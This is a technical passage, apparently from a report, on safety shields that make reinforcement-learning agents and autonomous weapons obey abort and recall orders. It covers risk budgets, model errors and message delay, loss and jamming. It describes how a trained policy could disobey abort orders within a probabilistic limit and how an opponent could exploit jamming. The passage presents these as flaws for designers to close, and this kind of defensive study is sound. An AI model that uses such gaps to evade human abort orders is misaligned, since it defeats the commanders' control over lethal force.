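Too short a horizon is dangerous. With $h = 2$, the shield lets the agent close at $d = 3$ because impact is three steps away, so the calculated risk is zero. With $h = 3$, the agent can reach $d = 3$, where even turning carries ten times the permitted risk. The shield matches the table only if $h$ is at least 4. For a recall order, the horizon must be at least as long as the deadline.

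Jansen and colleagues encountered this limit in the arcade game Pac-Man, using a horizon of ten steps. On a small board with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts on a larger board, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts on the largest board, the learner won no games with or without the shield. The ten-step horizon was too short to keep the learner from being surrounded.

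### Four small risks in a row

Even with a long enough horizon, a threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four decisions, each between a harmless action $A$ and an action $B$ that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The limit on the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps is also 0.1, so a policy may use $B$ at most once.

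A shield that evaluates each state afresh allows $B$ at the first decision, because the agent can choose $A$ from then on and stay within the limit. If the agent survives, the same reasoning allows $B$ at the second decision, and then at the third and fourth. A policy that always picks $B$ reaches a bad state with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,$$

more than three times the limit.

Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless prefer this kind of shield. They object that the alternative, which allows $B$ only if the agent has not used it before, blocks actions because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. It also tends to be conservative and hard to compute. Forbidding $B$ altogether would work in this example, but in other cases it can leave an agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

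The objection is reasonable if only future risk counts, since a risk that the agent has survived can do no more harm. But whoever approved the limit before launch approved 0.1 for the whole run, and that is surely the figure that matters for an abort order.

### Keeping account of the risk

Stricter thresholds are one remedy. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shields that switch to a backup policy, gives each step $t$ its own risk budget $\varepsilon_t$. It proves that if the budgets add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and the backup policy meets the limit from the start, then the total probability of a breach is at most $\varepsilon$. In the chain, four equal budgets of 0.025 would never allow $B$. A budget of 0.1 for the first step and zero for the rest would allow $B$ only at the first decision, which may not be where the agent needs it.

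The other remedy is to remember how much risk remains. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach to each state a number $q$, the highest breach probability still permitted from there. Along with its action, the agent assigns a new allowance $\alpha(s')$ to every possible next state. For a single action, these must satisfy

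$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q,$$

and no allowance may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

In the chain, the agent starts with $q = 0.1$. A bad state uses an allowance of 1, so the agent can choose $B$ only if $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,\alpha \le 0.1$, where $\alpha$ is the allowance if the agent survives. This forces $\alpha = 0$, and the shield blocks $B$ from then on. Choosing $A$ first would have kept the whole allowance for later. If the limit were 0.2, surviving one $B$ would leave an allowance of 0.11, enough for a second $B$ but not a third, and the total risk would be 0.19.

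Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the current state and allowance stays within the original limit, both during and after training. Their shield can also come close to the best reward that any safe policy could earn. The proof requires the true transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, and an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches that risk from below, so stopping it early underestimates the risk. TEMPESTPY avoids this with versions of the calculation that have guaranteed error bounds.

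*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar allowance without a known model, but measures it as expected discounted cost, so later breaches count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, disobeying an order at step 100 would count only 37% as much as disobeying one at the start, which few commanders would accept.

### Safe or permissive, but not both

An absolute shield prevents every breach and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for every probabilistic limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can do both.

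In their proof, chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can take a harmless action or one that certainly breaks the rule, and the limit on the probability of breaking it is 0.5. A policy that breaks the rule on only one side meets the limit, so a fully permissive shield must not interfere with it. But the shield observes only the side that the agent reaches, so it cannot stop a policy that breaks the rule on both sides without also interfering with one of the safe policies.

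Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. One is an *optimistic* shield, which keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken, weighted by the probability of getting that far. If a choice would take the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the chain, the first $B$ adds 0.1 and a second would add 0.09, so the shield blocks the second. In the left-right example, however, the total is only 0.5 on whichever side the agent reaches, so the shield allows the policy that always breaks the rule.

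A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about every path the agent did not take. It is safe, but in the experiments it permitted only the actions an absolute shield would permit. A *saturated* shield is also safe, and could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but have no algorithm that directly produces one. They approximate one by starting from an absolute shield and adding permitted choices one by one, checking the total risk each time.

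They tested a version that learns from the agent's own runs which choices to add. The table gives results for a delivery drone whose policy ignores safety and, without a shield, reaches a bad state with probability 0.240. The middle column shows a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest action but keeps no running total.

| Limit | Absolute shield | Shield with no running total | Shield built up between runs |
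|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000 (21% of actions allowed) | 0.001 (21%) | 0.009 (21%) |
| 0.05 | 0.000 (21%) | 0.001 (21%) | 0.049 (25%) |
| 0.2 | 0.000 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |

The shield with no running total was either nearly as strict as the absolute shield or had no effect. In a power-management task, it had no effect even at a limit of 0.01, and the probability of a breach was 0.479.

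Heck and colleagues prove that when a shield learns from runs, updating it at every step can let unsafe policies through, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself. A weapon with such a shield should therefore receive updates only between sorties.

### Disobeying on purpose

A limit on the probability of a breach applies equally to a failed rudder and a deliberate attack. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent choose among its actions at random, and so do Heck and colleagues. Suppose the steering is perfect, an abort order is in force at $d = 3$, and the limit is 0.01. A policy that turns 99 times in 100 and attacks once meets the limit exactly. If completed attacks earn reward, training will favour this policy over one that always turns.

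A commander who accepts a 1% limit because rudders fail does not mean to accept this. The drafter can prevent it by using the probabilities only to design the rule. The table for the approach shows that commanding a turn from $d = 4$ onwards keeps the risk of impact at 0.0001. The drafter can then write an absolute rule that the agent must command *turn* whenever an order is in force and $d$ is 4 or less. The shield can enforce this every time because it constrains the command and not the rudder. The latch on weapon release needs no threshold either, since a shield that has received the order can block every release command.

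### Computing before launch or in flight

Jansen and colleagues compute the risks beforehand and store them in a lookup table. The safety model for one Pac-Man board had about $10^{12}$ states, so they analysed it in pieces. The largest board took about six hours on a single processor core. Because the table stores risks rather than decisions about which actions to allow, the threshold can change during operation without a new calculation.

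They use this to relax the shield whenever the agent stops making progress on its task, and to tighten it again when progress resumes. A weapon should not have this feature, because an abort order is meant to stop progress on the attack, and the shield would loosen just when the order came into force.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the risks during operation instead. A robot travelling down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the software uses that time to analyse the actions available there. It considers only states within the horizon, and can repeat the analysis when another agent makes a move that had been uncertain. The method therefore suits environments too large or changeable to analyse in advance.

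The online calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, so the agent may reach its next decision before the shield is ready. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict the method to settings where the agent can wait. A weapon closing on a target cannot wait unless it has a safe holding action. Designers could sensibly compute the abort rule before launch and use the online method for slower decisions, such as choosing a route home.

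TEMPESTPY computes its shields in advance. For environments other than the toolkit's own grid worlds, the user has to write the model and a function that maps the agent's observations to model states. The current version lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

### Who sets the limit, and for what

Users set the threshold in TEMPESTPY. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone learned to fly in gusty wind with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0, it took a long detour round a building. With the other two, it could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with a threshold of 0 or no shield. A developer who wants good performance will therefore be tempted to raise the threshold. For an abort order, the threshold determines how many disobeyed orders are acceptable,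 so the people who will answer for the consequences should set it.

Risk thresholds also need a defined unit, such as a trip or a day. Jansen and colleagues suggest that a sensible rule for a self-driving taxi might limit the probability of a collision to 0.5%, but they do not say over what period. If the limit applied to each trip, a taxi making 20 trips a day could crash once every ten days on average.

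The table below assumes that a fleet flies 100 sorties under abort orders, with 100 decisions in each, and that breaches are independent.

| Chance of a breach per decision | At least one breach in a sortie | At least one breach in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Even with a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000, the fleet would more likely than not disobey at least one order over 10,000 independent trials. The probability is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%.

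Another fault of a limit per decision is that the total risk it permits depends on how often the policy decides. If an upgrade makes the policy decide ten times as often, the same threshold permits up to ten times as much risk per minute. A limit per sortie avoids this, and a shield that tracks its remaining allowance can enforce it. But a commander responsible for many weapons needs a limit for the fleet. The simplest way to enforce one is to divide it among the sorties in advance. For example, giving each of 100 sorties an allowance of 0.0001 keeps the probability of any breach across the fleet to at most 1%. This works even if breaches are not independent, because the probability of at least one breach cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

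The chance of at least one breach also depends on whether weapons fail independently. Suppose they all share a software fault that appears in every weapon at once or not at all. If each weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach per decision, the chance of any breach across the fleet could also be as low as 1 in 10,000, but if one happened, the whole fleet would disobey. The expected number of breaches is the same as when weapons fail independently. Judged only by the chance of at least one breach, this fleet would look much safer, so its commander also needs a limit on how many weapons can fail together.

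The limit should also be measured only over sorties that receive an abort order. If one sortie in 100 receives one, a weapon that fails to carry out 1% of its abort orders will have a breach in only 1 of every 10,000 sorties. A shield avoids this dilution if it is computed with the adversary choosing when the order comes, because its limit then has to hold even if every sortie receives an order.

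## What happens when the environment model is wrong

Every guarantee described so far, absolute or probabilistic, holds only within the model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model marks a dangerous state as safe, the shield will let the machine enter it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a conservative model, one that allows everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues define this through the model automaton. Let $s_0, s_1, \ldots$ be the states that the real environment passes through, $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ the agent's actions, and $f(s)$ the label of state $s$. The automaton moves according to

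$$q_{i+1} = \delta_M\big(q_i,\,(f(s_i),a_i)\big),$$

and the model is conservative if $q_i$ stays in the safe set $F_M$ throughout every run that the environment can produce.

A model that leaves out a single gale that can blow is therefore not conservative, however many imaginary gales it includes.

Tests can disprove that a model is conservative but cannot prove it. If engineers make 3,000 test flights and never meet a headwind above the modelled limit, they can be 95% confident only that such winds occur on fewer than about 1 flight in 1,000. That estimate holds only if later flights meet the same weather as the test flights, and the tests do not cover the actions of a real opponent.

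The proof needs a conservative model because the controller wins the game by default once the environment does something the model excludes. After that, no action can lose the game, so the shield allows every action. If a single shield enforces all of a weapon's rules, one gust of wind above the modelled limit would also lift the ban on release after an abort order.

### A correct shield and an overflowing tank

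In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, which holds 100 litres, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second can raise the level from 93 to 99 litres.

Now suppose a wider pipe lets the inflow reach 3 litres a second. The valve opens at 93 litres, 9 more litres flow in, and the tank overflows because it can't hold 102. The shield has worked exactly as proved, but with the right inflow in its model, it would have forbidden opening the valve above 90 litres.

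The model's error can be detected before the tank overflows, because the level after one second is 96 litres and the model allows at most 95. By then, however, the shield can't satisfy both rules. Closing the valve at once breaks the three-second rule, and leaving it open floods the room. Closing early only wears out the valve, so if the drafter had ranked preventing overflow above the three-second rule, the shield could close the valve immediately.

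The error can also stay hidden. If somebody is drawing 1 litre a second, the level rises by only 2 litres a second, which the model allows, and stops at 99. The tank could fill like this for years and overflow the first time nobody drew any water.

### How much each abort order assumes

Abort orders differ greatly in how much they require of the model.

| Order | What the model must get right | What could make it wrong |
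|---|---|---|
| No release while the order stands | Nothing leaves the weapon without a release command | A fault in the release mechanism |
| Turn away before impact | How fast the weapon turns, and how fast it closes on the target | Wind, damage, a target that moves |
| Home within $k$ steps | The slowest homeward speed along the whole route | Weather, damage, an opponent who blocks the route |

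A shield can enforce the ban on release even with a model that allows any environment behavior, since holding fire is almost always possible. Such a model is conservative, so no weather or enemy action can contradict it. Enforcement then depends only on the assumptions that the release mechanism works and the labels are correct.

There is a strong argument for giving the ban on release a separate shield with its own trivial model, because a gust that invalidates the flight model would then not affect the ban. The separation works if steering and release are separate commands, so that neither shield can leave the other without an allowed action. It doesn't work if the weapon is itself the munition, because holding fire then means turning away, so enforcing the order depends on the flight model.

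The weapon fails to turn away in time if the target moves towards it and the model assumed that the target would stay put. In the approach example, suppose that an abort order is in force at $d = 4$. The shield still allows *close*, because the model predicts that the next state is $d = 3$, where the agent can turn. If the target also advances by one step, the next state is $d = 2$ and impact is certain. The shield doesn't account for this advance because the environment player in the game chooses the worst move only from those that the drafter included.

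A return home is even more vulnerable to model errors because small errors add up over the route. A weapon recalled at cell 20 with a deadline of 20 steps must cover one cell per step. If it actually moves 5% slower, it is still one cell short at the deadline.

The rule also determines what a model can safely leave out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend dropping features that are irrelevant to safety, such as temperature for a delivery drone, because doing so can make the model much smaller. Temperature may well be irrelevant to avoiding buildings, but it matters to a recall deadline if cold weather weakens the battery. A model that is conservative for one rule may therefore not be conservative for another.

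### Models that are too cautious

Designers can guard against surprises by making the model allow for more of them, but each addition shrinks the winning region. Heck and colleagues point out that an absolute shield may block most actions, because it rules out even a tiny risk. Cano Córdoba reports that delayed observations make shields still more cautious, and concludes that the loss of performance calls into question whether deterministic shielding is viable.

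An overly cautious model can also make a weapon less safe. If the weapon keeps turning back in calm weather because its model assumes a gale, its operators will probably want a switch that turns the shield off. If the same shield enforces abort orders, the switch disables that enforcement too. A separate shield for the ban on release would interfere only when the policy tried to release under an abort order, so operators would have much less reason to disable it.

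Instead of widening the model, designers can check it during operation, measure the uncertain quantities, repair assumptions after they fail, or learn the model from data. Each approach replaces the original assumption with a different one.

### Checking the model during operation

A basic check of the model requires almost no extra computation, because the shield already runs the model automaton alongside the real environment. If the automaton enters its error state, that proves the model is wrong.

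Deciding what to do next is harder. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shields in the Graz thesis have undefined behaviour in this situation. *Runtime assurance* is the general term for monitoring a learned controller and switching to a trusted backup when the system leaves its operating envelope. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that this requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing as a predefined response when a system leaves the winning region.

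For a weapon, a sensible default is to treat a failed check like an abort order:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{mismatch} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{release}\;\mathsf{W}\;(\mathit{rearm} \wedge \neg\mathit{mismatch}))).$$

This rule is the cautious latch from earlier, with *abort* replaced by *mismatch*, a label that becomes true when an observation contradicts the model. It belongs in the separate shield, because in the main shield the default win would cancel the rule just when it was needed. Its drawback is that a harmless surprise, such as an unusually strong gust far from the target, also stops the attack.

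A check helps the agent turn away only if the error appears early enough. If the target has been advancing since the start of the approach, the agent goes from $d = 10$ to $d = 8$ in its first step, and the check fails while the agent still has room to turn. If the target first moves when the agent is at $d = 4$, the check fails at $d = 2$, when nothing can prevent impact.

The drafter can allow for one such surprise by making the agent turn at $d = 4$ whenever an order is in force. The last *close* then happens at $d = 5$, and even if the target advances in that step, the agent reaches $d = 3$ and can still turn. Each further surprise requires another step of margin, so the drafter has to decide how many to allow for.

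### Tightening the model with measurements

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with a cautious model and relax it as measurements arrive. An expert writes the equations of motion with some quantities left unknown, and gives the shield upper and lower bounds on them. Before deployment, a theorem prover helps establish that the shield is safe for any correct bounds. During operation, the software tightens the bounds, and the shield allows more actions.

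Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point. A train travelling at speed $v$ with braking rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. The driver's command $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If full braking is the command $-B$, the shield can rely on a braking rate of

$$b = \underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi},$$

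where $\underline{\theta}$ is the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\overline{\varphi}$ the upper bound on $\varphi$.

Measurement can reduce the braking distance the shield must reserve. If a train is travelling at 20 metres per second with $B = 1$ metre per second squared, and $\theta$ is known to be 1 and $\varphi$ to be at most 0.5, the shield must reserve $400/(2 \times 0.5) = 400$ metres. If $\varphi$ is really zero, 200 metres would be enough.

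Suppose that each measurement of $\varphi$ has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. After $n$ measurements with average $\hat{\varphi}$, the software can use the bound

$$\overline{\varphi} = \hat{\varphi} + \frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For a probability of one in a million, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75. If 25 measurements average zero, the bound is 0.095 and the reserved distance falls to 221 metres.

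Every new bound has some chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, which the software subtracts from a total safety budget. Feng and colleagues give one in a million as a typical budget. When too little remains, the software skips the update. A learned policy can allocate the budget and weight the measurements, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could discard every reading except the most favourable one. For a similar reason, the software may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

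Feng and colleagues present four case studies to demonstrate that the framework is safe and can handle kinds of uncertainty that earlier methods could not. A weapon could use the same idea for its turning rate. The commit point would start far from the target and move closer as the weapon measured its own turns.

The guarantee still requires equations of the right form, correct fixed limits and a known distribution of errors. If a sensor always reads 0.1 too low, averaging its readings will not reveal the error, however many there are. Damage is a more serious problem for a weapon, because the software only ever tightens its bounds. If a hit halves the weapon's turning rate in mid-flight, the shield keeps using the bound from before the hit, unless the expert included such damage in the equations.

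For probabilistic shields, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses robust Markov decision processes, in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in a given set. In the previous section's example of an approach with unreliable steering, a turn worked with probability 0.99, and a risk limit of 0.001 made the agent turn at $d = 4$. If engineers know only that the probability lies between 0.95 and 0.99, a robust shield must plan for 0.95. The risk of two failures in a row is then 0.0025, which is above the limit, so the agent must turn at $d = 5$. The guarantee holds only if the true probability is within the assumed range. If damage lowers it to 0.9, the guarantee lapses, just as it would if the shield relied on a single probability that was wrong. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) has the same kind of condition for sensor errors.

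These methods give different kinds of assurance, and *Towards Safe World Models* argues that they should not all be called "safe" without qualification. A proof about an abstract model, a proof for disturbances up to a stated size, and a successful hardware trial can each fail where the other two would hold. Anyone buying a weapon with a "verified" recall should ask which of the three "verified" means.

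### Repairing a broken assumption

The software from Georgescu and colleagues, described earlier, weakens the assumptions when one fails, so the drafter doesn't have to anticipate which one will. If no shield would otherwise exist, it weakens the rules too. It pauses the agent during the repair. It chooses how to weaken the rules by finding a strategy the environment could use to force a breach of the original ones. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a shield always exists for the repaired specification and that the agent can continue from its current state.

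In the mine, the fixed shield for both rules overrode the learner in 40% of steps, yet the learner never satisfied the repaired rules. With the repairing shield, the learner always satisfied them, and the shield intervened in only 19% of steps. Frequent intervention therefore doesn't show that a shield is working. The repairing shield reduced average reward only slightly, from −747 to −765. Two constrained-learning methods obeyed the rules throughout training, but satisfied them only about 1% of the time once methane and high water began to occur together.

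In the submarine game, the fixed shields failed because their winning regions came from the wrong rate of oxygen use. The repairing shield kept the oxygen rule in every evaluation run, as did a fixed shield built from the correct rate. The advantage of repair is that nobody has to know the correct rate beforehand.

Pausing for a repair would be difficult for a weapon, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while software rewrites its specification. It would need a safe holding action until the repair finished, and the repair time is hard to predict. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the repair loop can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

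Repair also begins only after something has gone wrong, and the new assumption need only fit what the software has observed so far. In the water tank, an inflow of 3 litres a second might lead to the assumption "at most 3", which an inflow of 4 would break. An opponent can keep producing such surprises, and Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work. On a weapon, it would be safer to let the software weaken its assumptions but not the abort rules. If no shield can enforce those rules under the weaker assumptions, the weapon should hold fire, and only people should be able to change the rules.

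### Learning the model from data

When nobody can write a model of the environment, software can try to learn one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this while the policy is training. It records each sequence of actions and results, and builds an automaton that reproduces them. It merges states that seem to behave alike, so the shield can block an action the agent has never tried if it resembles one that ended badly. The software regularly recomputes the shield as the automaton grows.

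The tests covered seven tasks, with 30 training runs per method on each. In all seven, training with the learned shield produced fewer bad episodes than training without a shield. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing task and about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, on a small board with a second, randomly moving robot.

Policies trained with the shield were usually at least as safe as those trained without one. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without a breach rose from 57% to 100%. But on the board with two robots it fell from 80% to 73%, and in a task about staying on a pavement it fell from 93% to 89%. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had generalized too far and blocked exploration needed for learning.

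Waga and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule once the learned model allows everything the real system can do. This is the same conservativeness condition as before, but meeting it now depends on whether training covered enough situations. A learned model of the water tank would include the wider pipe only if the pipe was there during training. The method also assumes that the same actions by the agent and the environment always have the same result, and Waga and colleagues removed hidden randomness from their test tasks to make this true.

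For abort orders, the number of mistakes made during learning is a serious obstacle. The 5,623 bad episodes happened with the shield on. That many mistakes would be acceptable only in a simulator, and the software would then learn a model of the simulator, including whatever its programmers got wrong about turning, weather or the enemy.

The shield would also have to treat unfamiliar actions differently. Waga and colleagues' shield allows any action whose result it has no record of, because blocking such actions would stop the policy from exploring. That is reasonable in training, but a deployed weapon has no need to explore. Under an abort order, its shield should allow an action only if the action's result is on record. If the record shows no safe action for the current state, the weapon needs a fallback that designers have tested separately.

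## Late, lost and forged orders

A shield can act only on the orders it receives. In the approach example, the agent can turn away as late as $d = 3$. If messages take two steps to arrive, an order sent at $d = 5$ reaches the agent at $d = 3$, and the agent obeys it. An order sent at $d = 4$ arrives at $d = 2$, which is too late. The commander's commit point is therefore $d = 5$, or $d = 3 + \delta$ for a delay of $\delta$ steps.

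The commander's screen may be out of date. If position reports also take two steps, the screen shows $d = 7$ when the agent is at $d = 5$. A commander who sends the order when the screen shows 6 is already too late, even though the agent appears to be three steps from the last point where it can turn.

The rule must allow for the delay too. Suppose it covers every order *sent* at $d \ge 3$. When the agent reaches $d = 3$, it can't yet know whether headquarters sent an order in this step or the one before. A correct shield would therefore make it turn every time, and the agent would never attack. A rule that permits attacks is

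$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{sent} \wedge d \ge 5) \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{impact}\big).$$

Slow steering has the same effect as a slow radio. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) note in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* that late observations and late actions are equivalent problems, so a drafter can add the two delays. If a turn takes effect one step after the command, the commander's commit point moves out to $d = 6$.

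### Shields for late information

Other information can arrive late too, such as the target's position. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes how to compute shields for a worst-case delay of $\delta$ steps. The shield stores the last observed state and the $\delta$ actions taken since then. These determine a set of states the agent might now be in, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

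Suppose an abort order is in force and the target may advance by one step at any time, so closing reduces $d$ by one or two. A shield with current information makes the agent turn at $d = 4$, because closing once more could bring it to $d = 2$. If the shield's information is two steps old, its last reading was $d = 8$, and the agent has closed twice since, then $d$ may now be 4, 5 or 6, so the agent must turn. If the target never moved, $d$ is 6 and the agent has turned two steps earlier than necessary.

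Adding a queue of pending actions to every state of the game is the obvious way to compute such a shield, but it makes the game grow exponentially with the delay. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, solve the game first without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. After each round they discard the states from which the controller loses, because it would also lose from them with a longer delay.

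Cano Córdoba and colleagues use this method in a driving simulator, where each step lasts half a second, and on a grid where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The table shows how the delay worsens the results. The grid figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Shield interventions | Time to compute a shield for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
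| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 34 seconds |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 119 seconds |

A delay of three steps reduced the robot's score by 37%. In the simulator, the shielded car avoided every collision, but it braked earlier as the delay grew. The shield switched on and off repeatedly because it guarded against worst cases that didn't happen. Occasionally the pedestrian model had no safe action, because it rounds continuous positions to a grid. This didn't lead to a breach in those tests, but a weapon would need a fallback action for such moments.

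When the shield replaces an action, it picks the replacement that leaves the agent the most steps from danger, averaged over the possible states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried picking the replacement that would tolerate the longest delay. The two methods gave similar results, so they recommend the one that takes less computation.

A designer unsure of the delay can plan for a long one. Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* that a controller that can win under one delay can also win under any shorter one. It could, for instance, ignore each message until it reaches the planned age. The shield should not delay an abort order this way. It can ban release as soon as the order arrives, because holding fire early breaks no rule.

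Delay also makes failures harder to explain. Without delay, whenever no shield exists, the software can print a plan by which the environment forces a breach. With delay there may be no such plan, so a drafter may learn only that no shield exists. Chen and colleagues give the example of a player who must name the same digit, 0 or 1, as an opponent before seeing the opponent's choice. The player can't be sure of matching it, but the opponent has no fixed sequence of digits that defeats every guess.

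A delay is much harder to handle when timing is uncertain. In Larsen and Zimmermann's example, a box moves along a conveyor belt, and a piston must push it off at the fourth position. The controller has to schedule the push 13 or 22 seconds ahead. If the box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each position, it will certainly be at the piston between 20 and 24 seconds after it reaches the second position, so a push scheduled 22 seconds ahead works. If it spends 6 to 10 seconds at each, it may leave the piston as early as 18 seconds or arrive as late as 20, so no schedule is safe. A commander with a slow radio faces the same difficulty when a weapon's closing speed varies.

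### Missed messages

All these shields assume a maximum delay, an assumption that fails if a message never arrives. *Provably Safe Multi-Robot Coordination with Unreliable Communication* presents an algorithm that keeps the probability that a robot fails to give way below a chosen threshold, given limits on the delay and on the probability of losing a message. The threshold is zero if messages can be late but are never lost.

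If a weapon receives no message, it can't determine whether headquarters has sent no order or the order was lost. To address this, headquarters can send a message at every step stating whether an abort order is in force. A missing message then means that something is wrong, and the drafter can add a rule that after $n$ missed messages in a row, the weapon behaves as if an abort order had arrived. A message that arrives after the modelled limit counts as missed. The rule is a safety property, and its automaton only has to count to $n$.

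A small $n$ causes false aborts. Suppose that each message has an independent 20% chance of being lost, and write $p$ for this probability. A run of $n$ misses begins when a received message is followed by $n$ lost ones, so the chance of at least one such run in $N$ steps is approximately

$$1 - e^{-N(1-p)p^n}.$$

The larger $n$ is, the longer an order can go unseen. If every message is lost from the moment headquarters first sends the order, the agent doesn't react until the $n$th miss, $n - 1$ steps later. It can still turn if the first message went out at $d = n + 2$ or earlier. The table assumes that the mission lasts 1,000 steps and ends with the approach, and that messages that do arrive are not delayed.

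| Misses before the weapon aborts | Missions with a false abort | Orders certain to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 99% | First sent at $d \ge 5$ |
| 5 | 22.5% | First sent at $d \ge 7$ |
| 6 | 5% | First sent at $d \ge 8$ |
| 8 | 0.2% | First sent at $d \ge 10$ |

With $n = 8$, only an order sent at the very start of the approach is certain to work. This hardly matters on an ordinary link, because an order first sent at $d = 7$ has five chances to arrive by $d = 3$, and the probability of losing all five is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. The small values of $n$ justify their false aborts only if the link can fail for many steps in a row.

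A better rule checks the link where it counts:

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{close} \wedge d = 3) \rightarrow \mathit{fresh}\big),$$

where *fresh* is true if at least one message has arrived in the last three steps, including the current one. The agent may pass its commit point only with recent confirmation that no order is in force. This protects orders first sent at $d \ge 5$, exactly as $n = 3$ does, but it stops only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of attacks by mistake. The counting rule does so much worse because it applies the same strict test to nearly a thousand steps where a short silence is harmless. It is still useful for a weapon that loses contact far from its target, and there $n$ can be large.

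If the agent can circle, the shield can respond to a silence by forbidding *close* until the next message arrives, rather than ending the attack. Every message includes whether an abort order is in force, which determines whether the agent may continue.

### Jamming

The false-abort figures were calculated by multiplying 20% by itself, which is correct only if losses are independent. A hill or a jammer blocks many messages in a row. A link that is dead for 200 consecutive steps out of 1,000 also loses 20% of its messages, but it triggers the counting rule in every mission for any $n$ up to 200.

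Modelling delays more accurately solves part of the problem. In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023) let the probability of the next delay depend on the current one, so their model can describe losses that come in clusters. They estimate these probabilities from recordings of a WiFi link. But someone jamming the link has no reason to reproduce the recorded patterns, and can block it when an order matters most.

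The cautious approach is to let the adversary control the communication link in the game. Chen and colleagues extend their method to message loss within a fixed bound, but an opponent may be able to block every message while the weapon approaches its target. The agent then can't tell whether headquarters has sent an abort order. If it attacks when it hears nothing, it will disobey some orders, but if it turns away, the opponent can stop every attack by blocking messages. No shield can avoid both problems, so someone has to choose which one to accept.

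### Abort or continue

The military objection to aborting when contact is lost is that it rewards jamming, because an opponent who can block the radio no longer needs to shoot the weapon down. It also defeats much of the purpose of an autonomous weapon, which is to operate where communications fail. But commanders also have reasons to want the abort, since friendly troops may have moved into the area after launch or a ceasefire may have begun. A wasted sortie usually does less harm than an attack on one's own side.

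When a weapon loses contact with its operators, the safety argument for aborting is that an abort order may have been sent but not received, and that people who could notice a mistake can no longer correct it. There are also weaker reasons to continue. A weapon that breaks off while intercepting an incoming missile leaves the people it was protecting exposed. Breaking off can also be dangerous if the weapon has nowhere safe to go with its munition. And if false aborts are frequent, operators may disable the rule.

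If an attack can wait, the weapon should abort by default when it loses contact. If it continues instead, an opponent can prevent an abort by blocking the order. Defence against an incoming missile is the most plausible exception, and there the drafter can permit force without contact only inside a fixed area and for a limited time.

A 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense took a position between the two. It required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, when communications were degraded or lost, not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. That rule alone didn't make a weapon break off an attack on a target that an operator had chosen. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, still lists degraded communications among the possible causes of weapon failure, according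 to Human Rights Watch (2023).

### Forged orders

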